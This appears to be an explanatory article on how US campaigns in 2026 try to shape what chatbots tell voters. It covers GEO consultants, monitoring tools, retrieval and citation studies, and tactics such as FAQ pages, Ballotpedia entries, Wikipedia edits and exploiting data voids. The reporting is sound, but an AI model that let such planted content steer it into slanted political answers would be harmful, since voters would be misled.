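# How US political campaigns try to shape what AI chatbots tell voters

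## What did the October 2026 report say, and what is generative engine optimization?

Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means changing material on the web so that AI chatbots use it when they answer questions. Businesses do it to get their products mentioned. Before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, some candidates, political groups and consultants started doing it too, to reach voters who ask ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok about a race and consider the answer when deciding how to vote.

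One detailed plan of this kind became public on October 26, 2026, when Reuters published a story based on documents it had seen. The Jerusalem Post also ran the story, as *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. The story centered on a PowerPoint presentation that Visigent, a firm in Austin, Texas, had written for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to Governor Maura Healey of Massachusetts. Visigent wrote that a campaign now has to compete to become "the recommendation inside the AI answer". It proposed to get the leading chatbots to present Minogue as the preferred choice on key issues, mainly by publishing policy pages in bulk and buying space on websites that chatbots already cite.

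### What the documents establish

The Jerusalem Post ran the story under a second, bolder headline, according to which candidates were already "convincing chatbots to respond to voters with campaign promotion". The reporting supports a narrower claim. *AI Users Are Asking Chatbots Who Deserves Their Vote* (2026), a summary published the same day by International Business Times, is closer to the reporting because it describes campaigns as trying to influence chatbots' answers.

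Reuters saw the presentation and quoted from it, and Visigent's chief executive, Thomas Howell, discussed the business on the record. He said six political campaigns were among the firm's clients but would not name them.

It is unknown whether Minogue's campaign bought the plan. The campaign did not return Reuters' calls and emails, and EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026) notes that Reuters never reported the campaign putting the proposal into practice. Minogue may or may not be among the six that Howell counted. Reuters also offered no before-and-after comparison of what chatbots wrote about Minogue, so the story contains no evidence that the method works. A sales presentation couldn't supply that evidence, since it shows only what a firm offers and how the firm wants a client to see the problem.

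Better evidence that real campaigns do this work comes from outside the Minogue documents. A fund affiliated with Run for Something, a progressive organization that recruits young people to run for office, sells a tool called CampSight, which tracks what chatbots write about a candidate and suggests changes. 尧 (2026), in *为成“首选”，美政治候选人为AI模型精心设计竞选信息*, a Chinese account of the Reuters story for the news site Guancha, reports a social media post in which Amanda Litman, the head of Run for Something, wrote that dozens of campaigns were using CampSight and more than 300 candidates and organizations were on its waiting list. These are the seller's own figures, but at least one customer has publicly described the work. Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for the Missouri legislature, told The New York Times, in *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), that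 he had rewritten parts of his campaign website after reading a CampSight report and kept working on his online presence every day.

### From a list of links to a single answer

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in prose. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that a company has trained on large amounts of text to predict and therefore produce text. The text a model learned from before its release is its training data. The earliest chatbots could use only this data, which, as The New York Times explains, made many of their answers about the news outdated almost at once. Current chatbots can also search the web and read pages before they answer, which is called retrieval. When an answer links to a page as its source, that link is a citation.

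Google applies the same idea to its search engine. It often shows an AI overview, a summary written by a language model, above the usual results. A voter can therefore read a machine-written answer about a candidate without choosing to use a chatbot.

The difference between training data and retrieval matters a great deal to a campaign with a deadline. A policy page published in October cannot be in the training data of a model released in August, but a chatbot that searches the web may find it within the day. Joe Bonilla, managing partner of the New York firm Relentless Awareness, spoke to Reuters about campaigns using "AI-influence training". The phrase is a little misleading, because the campaigns are changing what a finished model is likely to find when it searches the web, not training the model.

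Suppose a voter wants to know which candidate for governor would do more to bring down rents. An ordinary search engine returns a page of links, which might include the governor's housing page, the challenger's housing page, two local newspaper articles, a scorecard from a tenants' group and a Reddit thread. The voter can see each link and who published it, even if the challenger's page comes fifth, and opens one or two to compare the candidates for themselves.

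A chatbot might retrieve the same six pages and summarize them in four sentences: "The governor signed a law that allows denser building. The challenger promises a tax credit for developers. An economist in one of the newspapers expects the law to take years to have an effect. A renter who needs relief soon may therefore prefer the challenger." The chatbot lists its sources below, but the voter already has her answer and may never open them.

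In this example, the chatbot selected the information and made the comparison for the voter. If the challenger's site had carried only a slogan about housing, the answer would probably have omitted the tax credit and its last sentence might have reached the opposite conclusion, without the voter being able to tell. A page ranked fifth in search results is still listed, but this voter doesn't see a page that contributes nothing to the four-sentence answer. A campaign that states its policy clearly and specifically has some chance that the chatbot will repeat the statement in its own even tone, with the campaign's name reduced to a small link.

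Voters are most tempted to let a chatbot compare candidates when the ballot is long. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, describes Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter with dozens of local contests to decide. She photographed her ballot and turned to Claude. Few people would open half a dozen links for each of those contests, and many of the candidates have had little or no press coverage.

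### SEO, GEO and AEO

Generative engine optimization (GEO) extends to chatbots the older practice of search engine optimization (SEO), which means changing web pages so that they rank higher in search results. The term comes from a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues. Many people in politics prefer "answer engine optimization" (AEO), but people use the two names interchangeably. For example, Run for Something Action's *CampSight* is sold as "Answer Engine Optimization for Campaigns" and gives each client a daily number called a GEOScore.

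In WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), Jordan Haines, the chief technology officer of Run for Something, said that generative engine optimization (GEO) includes all the work of search engine optimization (SEO) and adds to it. Chatbots run ordinary searches, so a page that ranks badly is unlikely to reach them, and all the old advice still applies. But in SEO the job is largely done once the reader clicks, while in GEO the content of the page also affects what the chatbot uses, because it selects passages to assemble a coherent account of the race. Haines gave the policy section of a campaign website as an example. Campaigns used to keep these sections brief, but he now sees reason to write them out and to add pages of frequently asked questions.

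Success is also harder to define than in search, where anyone can check a site's ranking, at least roughly. A chatbot's answer can name a candidate without praise, praise one without citing the campaign's site, or cite the site and draw an unwelcome conclusion from it. The consultants' vocabulary doesn't clearly distinguish these outcomes. Visigent's presentation uses the measure "AI recommendation share", which EconoTimes explains as how often chatbots include a candidate in their answers. By that definition, an answer that brought up Minogue's housing plan only to call it thin would add to his share.

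### Google bombing and campaign SEO

Political attempts to steer what people find online are more than twenty years old. Google's early ranking method was based partly on the links to a page and the words in those links. If enough websites linked the same phrase to the same page, the page rose in the results for that phrase, even if the phrase appeared nowhere on it. People called this trick "Google bombing". In 2003 bloggers used it to make George W. Bush's official biography the top result for "miserable failure". The following year opponents of John Kerry linked the word "waffles" to his campaign website.

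Those were more or less pranks, but an effort before the 2006 midterms was closer to electioneering. Chris Bowers, a liberal blogger, asked others to link the names of about fifty Republican candidates to unflattering news articles, so that the articles would appear near the top of the results when voters searched for those names. In January 2007 Google changed its software, and most such bombs stopped working.

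Campaigns continued their ordinary SEO work, which drew less attention. This meant writing clear page titles, making sites readable by search engines, and getting the candidate's own page to the top of a search for the candidate's name. Campaigns have never been especially diligent about SEO, and strategists told the Washington news outlet NOTUS in 2026 that campaigns still did too little of it. The strategists also said it was misguided to expect campaigns to catch up on AEO within the year.

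A Google bomb could raise a page in the search results but could not change its text, and anyone who clicked saw at once what the source was. GEO is potentially a stronger tool because it is meant to influence the wording of the answer itself, where a campaign's phrasing and a reporter's can end up in the same sentence. But Google bombers knew which rule they were exploiting, while nobody outside the AI companies knows as much about how a chatbot weighs its sources. Beth Simone Noveck, a professor at Northeastern University who studies AI and democracy, told The New York Times that the models are changing and unpredictable, which makes the process very hard to control even for people who master some of the techniques. The AI companies can also respond to manipulation, as Google did. Their officials told NOTUS that they train their models to resist manipulation by anyone, including political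 actors.

### From spring to November 2026

About six months before the election, NOTUS interviewed more than a dozen strategists from both parties and found that most had no plan for chatbots. "Nobody has written that playbook yet," said Pat Dennis, the president of American Bridge 21st Century, a liberal group that researches Republican candidates' records. His group was among the few exceptions, having begun a serious effort in 2025 to publish its research in a form that chatbots could easily find. One national Republican strategist called the issue important but less urgent than getting a message out and contacting voters. Republicans thought they were ahead of Democrats in other uses of AI but were not sure they were ahead in this one.

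Some tools existed by then. The two chief analytics officers of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign had built Caucus AI, which records what several chatbots write about candidates in each state and which sources they use. CampSight followed in June. By July, The New York Times was describing a new industry. But Haines, who was selling one of these products, told the paper that everyone was "just grasping for some sort of tool".

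Early that summer, Run for Something also produced a case study of Tom Steyer, who had spent more than $200 million of his own money on California's primary for governor and finished third, one place short of advancing to the general election. The study found that chatbots had ranked him sixth on affordability for working-class voters, the cost of living and education funding. NOTUS, in an article that Stocktonia reprinted, cited the study and presented the chatbots' answers as one factor in his defeat. The rankings don't show that the answers hurt him. Steyer placed higher with voters than in those rankings, and a chatbot that reads news coverage may rank a candidate low for the same reasons that voters do. The study also came from an organization whose affiliated fund had just started marketing a remedy.

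By October, candidates were increasingly asking where they stood with AI and how to upgrade their websites for it, Tim Chambers of Dewey Digital, part of a political communications consultancy, told Marketplace in *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). The Reuters story followed a week later. It covered Visigent's six campaigns and included Bonilla's prediction that the practice would be "ubiquitous by the 2028 cycle".

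Bonilla's firm works for candidates, and nearly everyone who has described the growth of GEO in politics stands to earn money from it. Even so, the six campaigns reported at one firm and dozens at another are a small fraction of those run in an election that filled every House seat, about a third of the Senate and thousands of state legislative seats. Most of the work was also modest. Meg Schwenzfeier, a co-founder of Caucus AI, told Reuters that the focus in 2026 had been on getting candidates' own websites to appear in chatbots' results.

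## How does a chatbot put together an answer about a candidate?

When a voter asks a chatbot who is best on housing in a race for governor, the program usually goes through six steps: it decides whether to search the web, writes search queries, receives results, selects passages from them, composes an answer and attaches citations. A campaign can influence some of these steps through the material it publishes, but it has little influence over others. Outsiders mostly learn how the steps work by asking chatbots questions and studying the replies.

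### From the question to the search results

A chatbot that doesn't search the web has only its training data. For GPT-5.5, ChatGPT's default model in mid-2026, that data ends on December 1, 2025, according to Stuff, a technology magazine.

Chatbots that can search don't always do so. Hours after the US military raid in Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT answered a question about it with "That didn't happen." Wired attributed the error to the model's training data, which ended in September 2024. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center doubted this explanation, Columbia Journalism Review reported. They asked the same question and got some up-to-date answers, which wouldn't have happened if the age of the training data were the real limit.

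Chatbots give worse answers when they skip the search. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about elections in ten states. They did the study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies disinformation. On questions about voting rules, 71% of all the English answers were accurate and complete. Among answers without citations, where the model had probably not searched, only a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were.

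Nothing on a campaign's website can affect the chatbot's first decision, whether to search, because the chatbot hasn't read the website yet. The voter's wording and the company's settings may affect it. If the chatbot doesn't search, the challenger's new housing page won't affect the answer.

If the chatbot does search, it writes its own queries rather than just passing on the voter's words, perhaps "governor candidates 2026 housing policy" and a few variations. These queries can already favor one candidate. *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches* (Mohanadasan, 2026) analyzes 60 ChatGPT conversations and reports that the model wrote brand names into its queries before it had fetched a single page. The paper covers companies, and nobody seems to have published the same test for candidates. But if a model treats politicians the same way, it may search for the governor's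 housing record by name and never search for the challenger's. A campaign couldn't fix that in the month before the election, because the names would come from training data.

Published material starts to matter when the chatbot's queries reach a search engine. Jordan Haines of Run for Something told WTOP that the search has to turn up the race, as an actual race, and then the candidate. His colleague Amanda Litman said in the article Stocktonia reprinted that chatbots had for a while left out the Democrat when asked about Mississippi's US Senate race. She blamed a lack of well-structured information about the race, not malice.

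Such omissions are common. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the election administration nonprofit States United, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI overviews in January and February 2026. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers. Arizona, where at least nine people had declared and filing was still open, accounted for much of this. The figure would presumably have been lower in October, after the ballots were printed. But answers about little-known candidates for the state legislature may not improve in the same way, because few reporters write about those races at any time of year.

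The search results matter so much because models are good at reading what the search finds. Researchers tested six commercial chatbots on the day's news and described the results for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research. Models that had retrieved a correct source almost always got the correct answer from it. Most failures happened because the search didn't find the right article. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots often used an English-language source about the same broad topic instead, with little or no sign that they had done so. They cited English Wikipedia most often for those questions. Similarly, if the search misses the challenger's housing page, a chatbot could easily answer from a general article about the governor's race and sound just as confident.

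For questions about how to vote, AI companies have a source other than the open web. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies information on registration, deadlines and polling places, according to *Voters are using AI to fact-check* in the newsletter anchorchange. These agreements mainly cover procedure, so chatbots still use the open web, where campaigns publish, to answer the question about housing.

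### From the results to the answer

The chatbot now has a set of pages with far more text than it will use, so it picks out the passages that seem to answer the question. This step gives a campaign its best chance to influence the answer. *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries* (Gehrke, 2026) describes an audit by the Democratic consultancy GPS Impact in the month before the March 3, 2026 primaries. James Talarico's website described him again and again as a state representative, a former middle school teacher and a Presbyterian seminarian, and AI summaries often repeated that description.

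A memorable campaign phrase can also appear in a chatbot's answer. When Caucus AI asked three chatbots about Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Alaska, all of them cited her slogan, "Fish. Family. Freedom." Meg Schwenzfeier of Caucus AI told The New York Times that the firm was still exploring why. The reason may be that the slogan is unusual and that local reporters kept quoting it.

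The model then writes the answer, and the campaign loses most of its influence. The campaign can supply a fact or a phrase, but the model compares the candidates, within its company's rules for political answers. Much also depends on how the question is framed. A NOTUS reporter asked ChatGPT about Roy Cooper, the Democratic Senate nominee in North Carolina, and his record on crime. The reply gave the argument of critics who call him soft on crime, then his supporters' defense. When the reporter asked whether moderate Republicans should support Cooper, ChatGPT called him "a poor fit". Cooper's website was presumably the same for both questions. Republicans had spent months attacking him on crime, and the first answer included their argument but attributed it to unnamed "critics".

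Answers also vary between voters and between attempts, so a campaign learns very little about its standing by asking ChatGPT one question. Because of this variation, CampSight asks its questions as invented voters. Litman said that a single mother worried about child care may get a different answer than a retiree who thinks mostly about Social Security.

Sometimes the company decides not to answer at all. Google's written election summaries averaged about 225 words in States United's test until around February 2, 2026, when, partway through the test, Google began replacing many of them with a list of links. It switched between the two over the following weeks, and candidates could do nothing about it.

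Finally, the chatbot attaches citations, which are a less reliable record of where the answer came from than they appear to be. States United points to a study that The New York Times commissioned in early 2026, in which Google's AI overviews cited pages that didn't support the overviews' statements at a rate of 37% to 56%, depending on the model. The study's questions were about general topics, not elections. Still, every count of chatbots' sources is a count of links, so it can miss pages that shaped an answer and include pages that didn't.

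### The slow route through training data

A campaign can also influence answers through training data, but very slowly. AI companies collect huge numbers of web pages, partly with their own crawlers, which are programs that visit and copy websites. They also use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives away its archive of the web. According to Thunderbit, a software vendor, most open-weight models, which anyone can download, are trained on this archive. The companies filter the text and train a model on it, which takes weeks or months and costs so much that they do it in batches. Voters see the result when a company releases a new version of its model.

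A campaign can't tell whether a given page made it through the filtering into the training data, or how much it counted there. One page on housing is a tiny part of that data, while a politician whom newspapers have covered for twenty years appears in thousands of descriptions. Those descriptions can affect the answer even if the chatbot searches the web, because they can influence the names in its queries and the wording of its answer.

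Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found signs of such a lag when it tracked how AI products reported changing facts over 52 days. Three weeks after an event, one in five factually correct answers still used language from before it. Similarly, a chatbot might mention a challenger's new housing plan but still call him a single-issue candidate. The lag could come from training data or from old pages that turn up in searches. A June 2000 Texas Monthly profile of John Cornyn, for example, appeared repeatedly in AI summaries about the Texas primary.

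### Twelve minutes from Wikipedia to an answer

In an experiment by Caucus AI, content newly published on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes. No company retrains a model that quickly, so the chatbot must have found the text by searching.

The New York Times did not report how many trials the experiment included, which chatbot it used or what the article was about. A single trial would show that text can travel this fast, but not that it usually does. Wikipedia is also a favorable case, because search engines revisit it constantly and most edits appear on the site immediately. A new page on a small campaign website may well take longer to reach the search results.

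How quickly a chatbot picks up changes appears to depend on the product. Of the AI products Seer Interactive followed for 52 days, some picked up changes within hours, others within one or two days, and two not at all. The agency attributed the difference to whether a product retrieves pages from the web at all.

In its blog post about the experiment, Caucus AI concluded that candidates can already insert information into chatbots' answers "quickly, unvetted and without anyone on the other side watching". The firm has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells a service that monitors chatbots' answers. "Unvetted" is also only partly right, because Wikipedia's volunteer editors do check changes, particularly to articles about politicians in an election year. Strategists told NOTUS that campaigns already found the site harder to edit than it used to be. But a chatbot can still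 repeat a false sentence to voters before an editor removes it.

### Which sources chatbots cite on elections

Whether a campaign can influence chatbots' answers through its own pages depends on what other sources the chatbots use. Four groups have studied this during the 2026 campaign. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the groups asked different kinds of questions.

The largest count comes from Evertune, a company that sells generative engine optimization (GEO) to businesses. Orchestra, a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats, commissioned the study, and David Plouffe, who managed Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, advised on it. For *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, Evertune ran 63,000 prompts in July 2026 through six products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI overviews. The prompts covered the top issues nationwide, the two parties'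 positions on them, the top issues in Georgia's Senate race and the positions of its two candidates, Democratic senator Jon Ossoff and Republican representative Mike Collins.

About 86% of ChatGPT's sources on the midterms were earned media, meaning coverage by outlets that the campaign neither owns nor pays, and most of these were news sites. The share was 41% across all the prompts that Evertune, which ordinarily tracks brands, ran in July. Evertune takes the gap as a sign that AI companies have steered their models toward trusted sources on elections. That's possible, but the comparison can't establish it, because a question about running shoes naturally leads to shops and manufacturers, while a question about a Senate race leads to newspapers, where most writing about Senate races appears.

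The most encouraging finding for campaigns was that Ossoff's detailed, clearly labeled issue pages gave him an advantage over Collins in citations. The researchers wrote that "answer engines repeatedly return to Ossoff pages", as NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reported. They also found that the individual pages chatbots relied on most were explainers, some from news outlets and some from parties and campaigns. This is compatible with the 86%, because a newspaper's citations are spread over hundreds of articles, while a campaign has perhaps one page on housing, which a chatbot can use every time somebody asks.

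Ossoff's advantage may come partly from his prominence as a sitting senator in one of the most closely watched races in the country. A comparison of two candidates can't separate that effect from the quality of his website. The Democrats also didn't come out ahead on everything, since chatbots explained the Republican economic message, which combined more energy production with cheaper government, more coherently than the Democratic one. The researchers suggested that models repeat a message more coherently when a party has framed it the same way in campaign material, official records and news coverage.

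GPS Impact's audit in Texas measured how much of an answer's sourcing a candidate controls, counting campaign websites, official sites and the candidate's own video and social media channels. These sources made up about 15% of the citations in answers about Jasmine Crockett, 19% for Ken Paxton and 20% for Cornyn. On questions about issues, the shares rose to nearly 30% for Crockett, 24% for Paxton and 33% for Cornyn. Talarico controlled a smaller share, with independent outlets making up about 87% of the sources in answers about him and an even higher share on issues.

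A voter who asks about housing is more likely to get the candidate's own material than a voter who asks about a scandal, though most of the links still lead elsewhere. Some of the material also isn't available to every candidate. Paxton's campaign website had little besides requests for donations and data, but his official presence as attorney general made up for it. In this audit and earlier ones, GPS Impact found that AI systems favored government sites and older official ones, even when a campaign's site had similar content. If that holds generally, a challenger such as Mike Minogue in Massachusetts starts at a disadvantage against a governor who has an official website.

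States United counted 3,481 links and got a very different mix:

| Type of source | Share of links |
|---|---|
| State and local government | 41.5% |
| Nonpartisan nonprofits | 23.6% |
| News outlets | 15.0% |
| Wikipedia | 12.3% |
| Reddit, YouTube and other mixed or unreliable sites | 7.6% |

Most of the study's questions were about procedure, such as how to register or where to vote, and government offices publish those answers. When the researchers asked who was running, ChatGPT relied on Wikipedia. Its answers about candidates for governor contained an average of 5.6 Wikipedia links each, and those about candidates for attorney general and secretary of state averaged more than six. In nearly all versions of the test, none of the answers about candidates linked directly to a state election site, which has the official list of candidates. Wikipedia is therefore more important to candidates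 than one would guess from the 12.3% figure, and Caucus AI's 12 minutes are more worrying.

Run for Something studied chatbots' answers while building CampSight, and its leaders have described the results in interviews rather than in published counts. Litman said Ballotpedia, a nonprofit encyclopedia of American politics, was "a huge source of information". Chatbots cited Reddit and LinkedIn far more than Facebook or Instagram. In answers about Tom Steyer, threads from Reddit's California forum often appeared beside reporting from CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom. Haines told WTOP that chatbots used local news more than national news and rarely used articles behind a paywall, even ones that ranked high in an ordinary Google search. He also got different sources and answers when he asked the same question in another language.

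The Texas audit's findings on local news match Haines's. The Texas Tribune and Houston Public Media were the most cited outlets, and the top ten also included two Austin news organizations and a local Fox station. The Times of India, which is unlikely to be on a campaign's media list, was in the top ten too. It publishes a lot about American politics in a form that ranks well in search engines.

### Differences between chatbots

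Strategists told NOTUS in the spring that Google's Gemini relies more on YouTube, which Google also owns, and that Elon Musk's Grok relies more on X, which Musk also owns. There is some evidence for the claim about Gemini but little for the one about Grok.

De la Fuente and colleagues also gave the models leading questions based on disputed claims about elections. YouTube made up 77% of the social media links in Gemini's answers, but on ordinary questions about voting, social media of every kind made up only about 1% of Gemini's citations. Video may matter more in answers about candidates. Evertune's study found that chatbots frequently cited YouTube clips of interviews and news coverage, and in Texas AI answers repeatedly mentioned Talarico's appearances on The View and Stephen Colbert's show.

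None of the six models, including Grok, linked to X. But the researchers reached Grok through a connection meant for software developers, and the version people use inside X may behave differently. MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of a conservative media watchdog, asked Grok about the November 2025 elections in Virginia and New York City to show that it favored Democrats. The group complained about sources such as The Associated Press, CNN, The Guardian and Wikipedia, which Grok cited at least six times in its answer on Virginia. None of the sources it listed was a post on X. The test was small and the group had a point to make, but the results give little sign that Grok relies on Musk's platform for political information.

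Meta's model, Muse Spark, was the clearest case of a chatbot favoring its own company's sites, which the strategists hadn't mentioned. On disputed claims, 20% of its citations were to social media, and 99% of those were to Facebook and Instagram. Litman's advice that chatbots largely ignore these two sites therefore doesn't apply to Meta's. In contrast, 95% of the citations ChatGPT's model gave on voting rules were to government sources, compared with 38% for Gemini, which cited three times as many pages in total. Those two models were nevertheless the most accurate of the six. Since a campaign can't know which chatbot a voter will use, it has reason to put the same facts in several places.

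### Pages that chatbots cannot read

Chatbots never select passages from many pages, in some cases because the publisher keeps chatbots out. A text file on a website, called robots.txt, can list the crawlers that may not read the site. Crawlers can ignore the file, so some publishers also use software that blocks them. The New York Times does this, according to the article in Stocktonia. Run for Something found that chatbots often left out news companies that had sued AI companies or had paywalls.

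The blocks affect both the training data and the pages a chatbot fetches to answer a question. BuzzStream, a company that sells public relations software, examined the files of 100 leading news sites in the US and Britain for *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* (2025). Search Engine Journal reported that 79% of the sites blocked at least one crawler that gathers training data, and 71% blocked at least one that fetches pages while a user waits for an answer. A newspaper may only want to stop AI companies from training on its archive for free, but if it also blocks the second kind of crawler, its report on the candidates' housing plans may be missing from the answer the voter gets.

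Blocking doesn't always work. The New York Times was among the ten outlets that AI overviews cited most in the Texas primary. A likely reason is that Google writes its overviews from the same index as its ordinary search results, which few newspapers can do without.

Campaigns make other pages unreadable to crawlers by accident. Many of Talarico's issue pages sat behind links that worked only if the visitor's browser ran JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive. A person wouldn't notice, but many crawlers don't run JavaScript and so never reach the pages. Gehrke thinks this pushes AI systems toward news coverage, Wikipedia or the opponent's messaging, which is consistent with the small share of Talarico's own material in answers about him. The code of Paxton's site still contained "lorem ipsum", a designer's placeholder text that was hidden from visitors but readable by crawlers.

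Deliberate blocking also varies with an outlet's political leaning and factual reliability. Dewey Square Group, a Washington public affairs firm that helps clients check how accessible their websites are to chatbots, studied 27 AI crawlers and 153 US news and political outlets, which it sorted on both measures using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Two organizations founded by the Democratic-leaning strategist Page Gardner, PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good, released the results in February 2026. Their announcement, *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk*, reports that center-left outlets were less than 40% accessible to the crawlers and far-right outlets nearly 80%. Sites rated "very low" for factual accuracy were about 90% accessible, while highly factual ones were below 50%.

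The firm's clients include labor unions, and Democrats would like to publicize the finding, but academic researchers found the same pattern independently. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of misinformation sites. It found that 60% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

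Chatbots don't necessarily use a site just because it is open to crawlers. Dewey Square studied crawlers that gather training data, but AI companies filter that data and also pay some publishers for access to their articles. When chatbots search the web, low-quality sites don't seem to dominate their sources. De la Fuente and colleagues found that none of the six models tended to cite partisan sources on voting rules, and most of ChatGPT's sources in Evertune's study were news sites. Those subjects were heavily covered, though, and there may be no reputable article to counter a false story about a candidate for county commissioner.

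In Texas, the chatbots did cite partisan outlets when asked about controversies. Answers about disputes involving Crockett regularly cited Fox News and the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative site. Talarico had attracted about as many negative stories, in Gehrke's judgment, but answers about him cited right-leaning sources only a third as often. The chatbots easily found attacks on Crockett but very little from her campaign or its allies in reply.

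## What do campaigns do to change the answers?

A campaign that wants better answers from chatbots usually starts by asking them questions and recording their answers and the pages they cite. It then rewrites its own website, fills in its entries on Ballotpedia and Wikipedia, adds material on Reddit and YouTube, and tries to get coverage on sites that chatbots already cite. Finally, it asks the same questions again. Few campaigns do all of this, and they have less control over pages on other sites than over their own. Published prices range from $9 a month for software to $50,000 a month for a consultant who also buys media.

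### Recording the answers

A volunteer can do the first step for free by typing questions into ChatGPT and saving the replies. But the replies vary so much that a useful record requires asking many questions many times, which is tedious by hand. CampSight, which Run for Something's staff spent close to a year building, automates this work. It grew out of their attempt to find out what ChatGPT was telling people about the roughly 400 candidates the organization had endorsed.

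CampSight opens real browser sessions and types in questions as a voter would, Stocktonia reported. This should bring its results closer to what voters see than tests run through an interface for software developers. It lists the sources behind the answers, compares the answers with the candidate's self-description and other campaigns' results, and recommends changes. Amanda Litman says candidates should review those recommendations themselves. When Run for Something (2026) announced the tool in June, it had already analyzed more than 300,000 test conversations about campaigns. Tools of this kind have no access to real voters' questions, so a campaign still has to guess what voters ask.

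The basic subscription costs between $9 and $250 a month. Campaigns in larger races, at the state and federal level, pay a custom price that includes a "dedicated strategist", according to 尧's account of the Reuters story. Dustin Lloyd, the Missouri candidate, called the tool "very affordable for a grassroots candidate". Caucus AI tracks what chatbots write about every candidate for the Senate, the House and governor.

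Monitoring chatbot answers can be useful even when a campaign can't change them, because canvassers who have read an answer beforehand can respond when a voter brings it up. Jordan Haines told WTOP that voters used to ask canvassers about things they had seen on social media, but now ask whether a ChatGPT answer about the candidate is true.

The campaign can then see from the list of cited pages where to work. The list can be long, and Rob Flaherty, deputy manager of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, told NOTUS that the number of sources was the challenge.

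### Rewriting the campaign's own website

A campaign's own site is the natural place to start because the campaign controls every word on it. Changes mainly take the time of the people who write the pages and maintain the code. Orchestra advised campaigns in its study to treat their websites as resources, not just as fundraising hubs. According to NOTUS, it also recommended content that "starts with a problem", because that is how voters begin conversations with chatbots.

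This often means writing questions and answers. For example, a challenger for governor might promise a tax credit for housing developers. A traditional issues page might have the heading "A home for every family" and two sentences about opportunity. The new page would have the question "What would she do about high rents?", followed immediately by the size of the credit, who could claim it and when it would start. A chatbot searching for a passage about rents could use that answer almost word for word. Lloyd put a page of questions and answers about himself on his site, and he says chatbots' answers changed afterward. CampSight also suggested wording for his policy pages and explained which keywords would stand out.

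Some of the changes are invisible to a site's visitors. One example is structured data, which consists of labels in a page's code that identify pieces of text for computer programs. The labels can mark one sentence as a question and the next as its answer, or mark a name as a person's. Some sites also publish an index for AI programs. Run for Something's index of its own site is a plain list of links, each followed by a short description. It's unclear how much chatbots use such lists.

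Campaigns also remove obstacles to AI crawlers, such as robots.txt blocks and pages that depend on JavaScript. Policy papers in PDF files are harder for AI systems to read than ordinary web pages, and some security services block AI crawlers unless the site's owner changes a setting. Dewey Square audits clients' websites for problems like these. Its digital chief, Tim Chambers, told The New York Times that clients were considering whether they had to redesign their sites to suit software as well as people.

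A campaign website can rate well and still go uncited by AI, as happened in the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey. Mike Gehrke of the Democratic consultancy GPS Impact described his firm's test of campaign sites in *The 'Do My Own Research' Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, an article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections. The firm scored each site on six criteria, including clarity and technical structure. The site of the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, got 74, among the highest scores in the test. But when the firm asked Google's AI what Ciattarelli would do on health care, the answer cited none of his pages. Its sources included Planned Parenthood and the labor federation New Jersey AFL-CIO, which had both endorsed his opponent, Mikie Sherrill. Gehrke blamed the site's lack of structured data, a clear question-and-answer format, and a newsroom with fresh, quotable updates.

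Sherrill's site scored only 66, because it relied heavily on JavaScript and kept its policy material in PDFs. Yet about half of the citations in Google's AI answers about her were to pages she controlled, a far larger share than for any of the Texas Senate candidates the firm studied later. Her opponent's site scored higher, but his share was smaller. Gehrke attributes Sherrill's share to her other online material, especially her official congressional website and her YouTube channel. Most candidates can't copy her main advantage, the congressional website, because challengers don't have one and House rules prohibit members from using theirs for campaigning.

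In a larger study, the Center for Campaign Innovation, a conservative nonprofit, examined 3,816 chatbot answers about 161 candidates for the House and Senate. EconoTimes reported that campaign websites appeared in 55% of the answers but made up only 15% of the citations, or about one link in an average answer with six or seven. Regional newspapers and broadcasters had twice that share of citations. A campaign that perfects its website therefore improves only one of several sources, though it is the only one the campaign fully controls.

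### Ballotpedia, Wikipedia and a race that chatbots didn't recognize

For candidates in obscure races, the reference sites may matter more than their own websites. Haines worked with a candidate for the little-known elected board of directors of the Denver area's transit district. Haines told Marketplace that CampSight found chatbots often responded to questions about such races by saying the position wasn't a real office.

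The chatbots lacked information about the race as well as the candidate, so a better campaign website wouldn't have solved the problem. According to Haines, the candidate therefore made sure that everyone running, including his rivals, had a page on Ballotpedia, purely to get the contest onto the site. Few campaigns for a well-known office would make their rivals easier to find, but this candidate needed his opponents listed because a chatbot is more likely to recognize an election if it finds more than one person running in it.

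Researchers call this a data void, a question with so little reliable material online that a few pages can determine the answer. This helps explain why Haines told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control", while Beth Simone Noveck considers the process very hard to control. Haines mostly works with local candidates, for whom a single new profile can double the material online about them, while a Senate candidate who adds a page is adding it to thousands.

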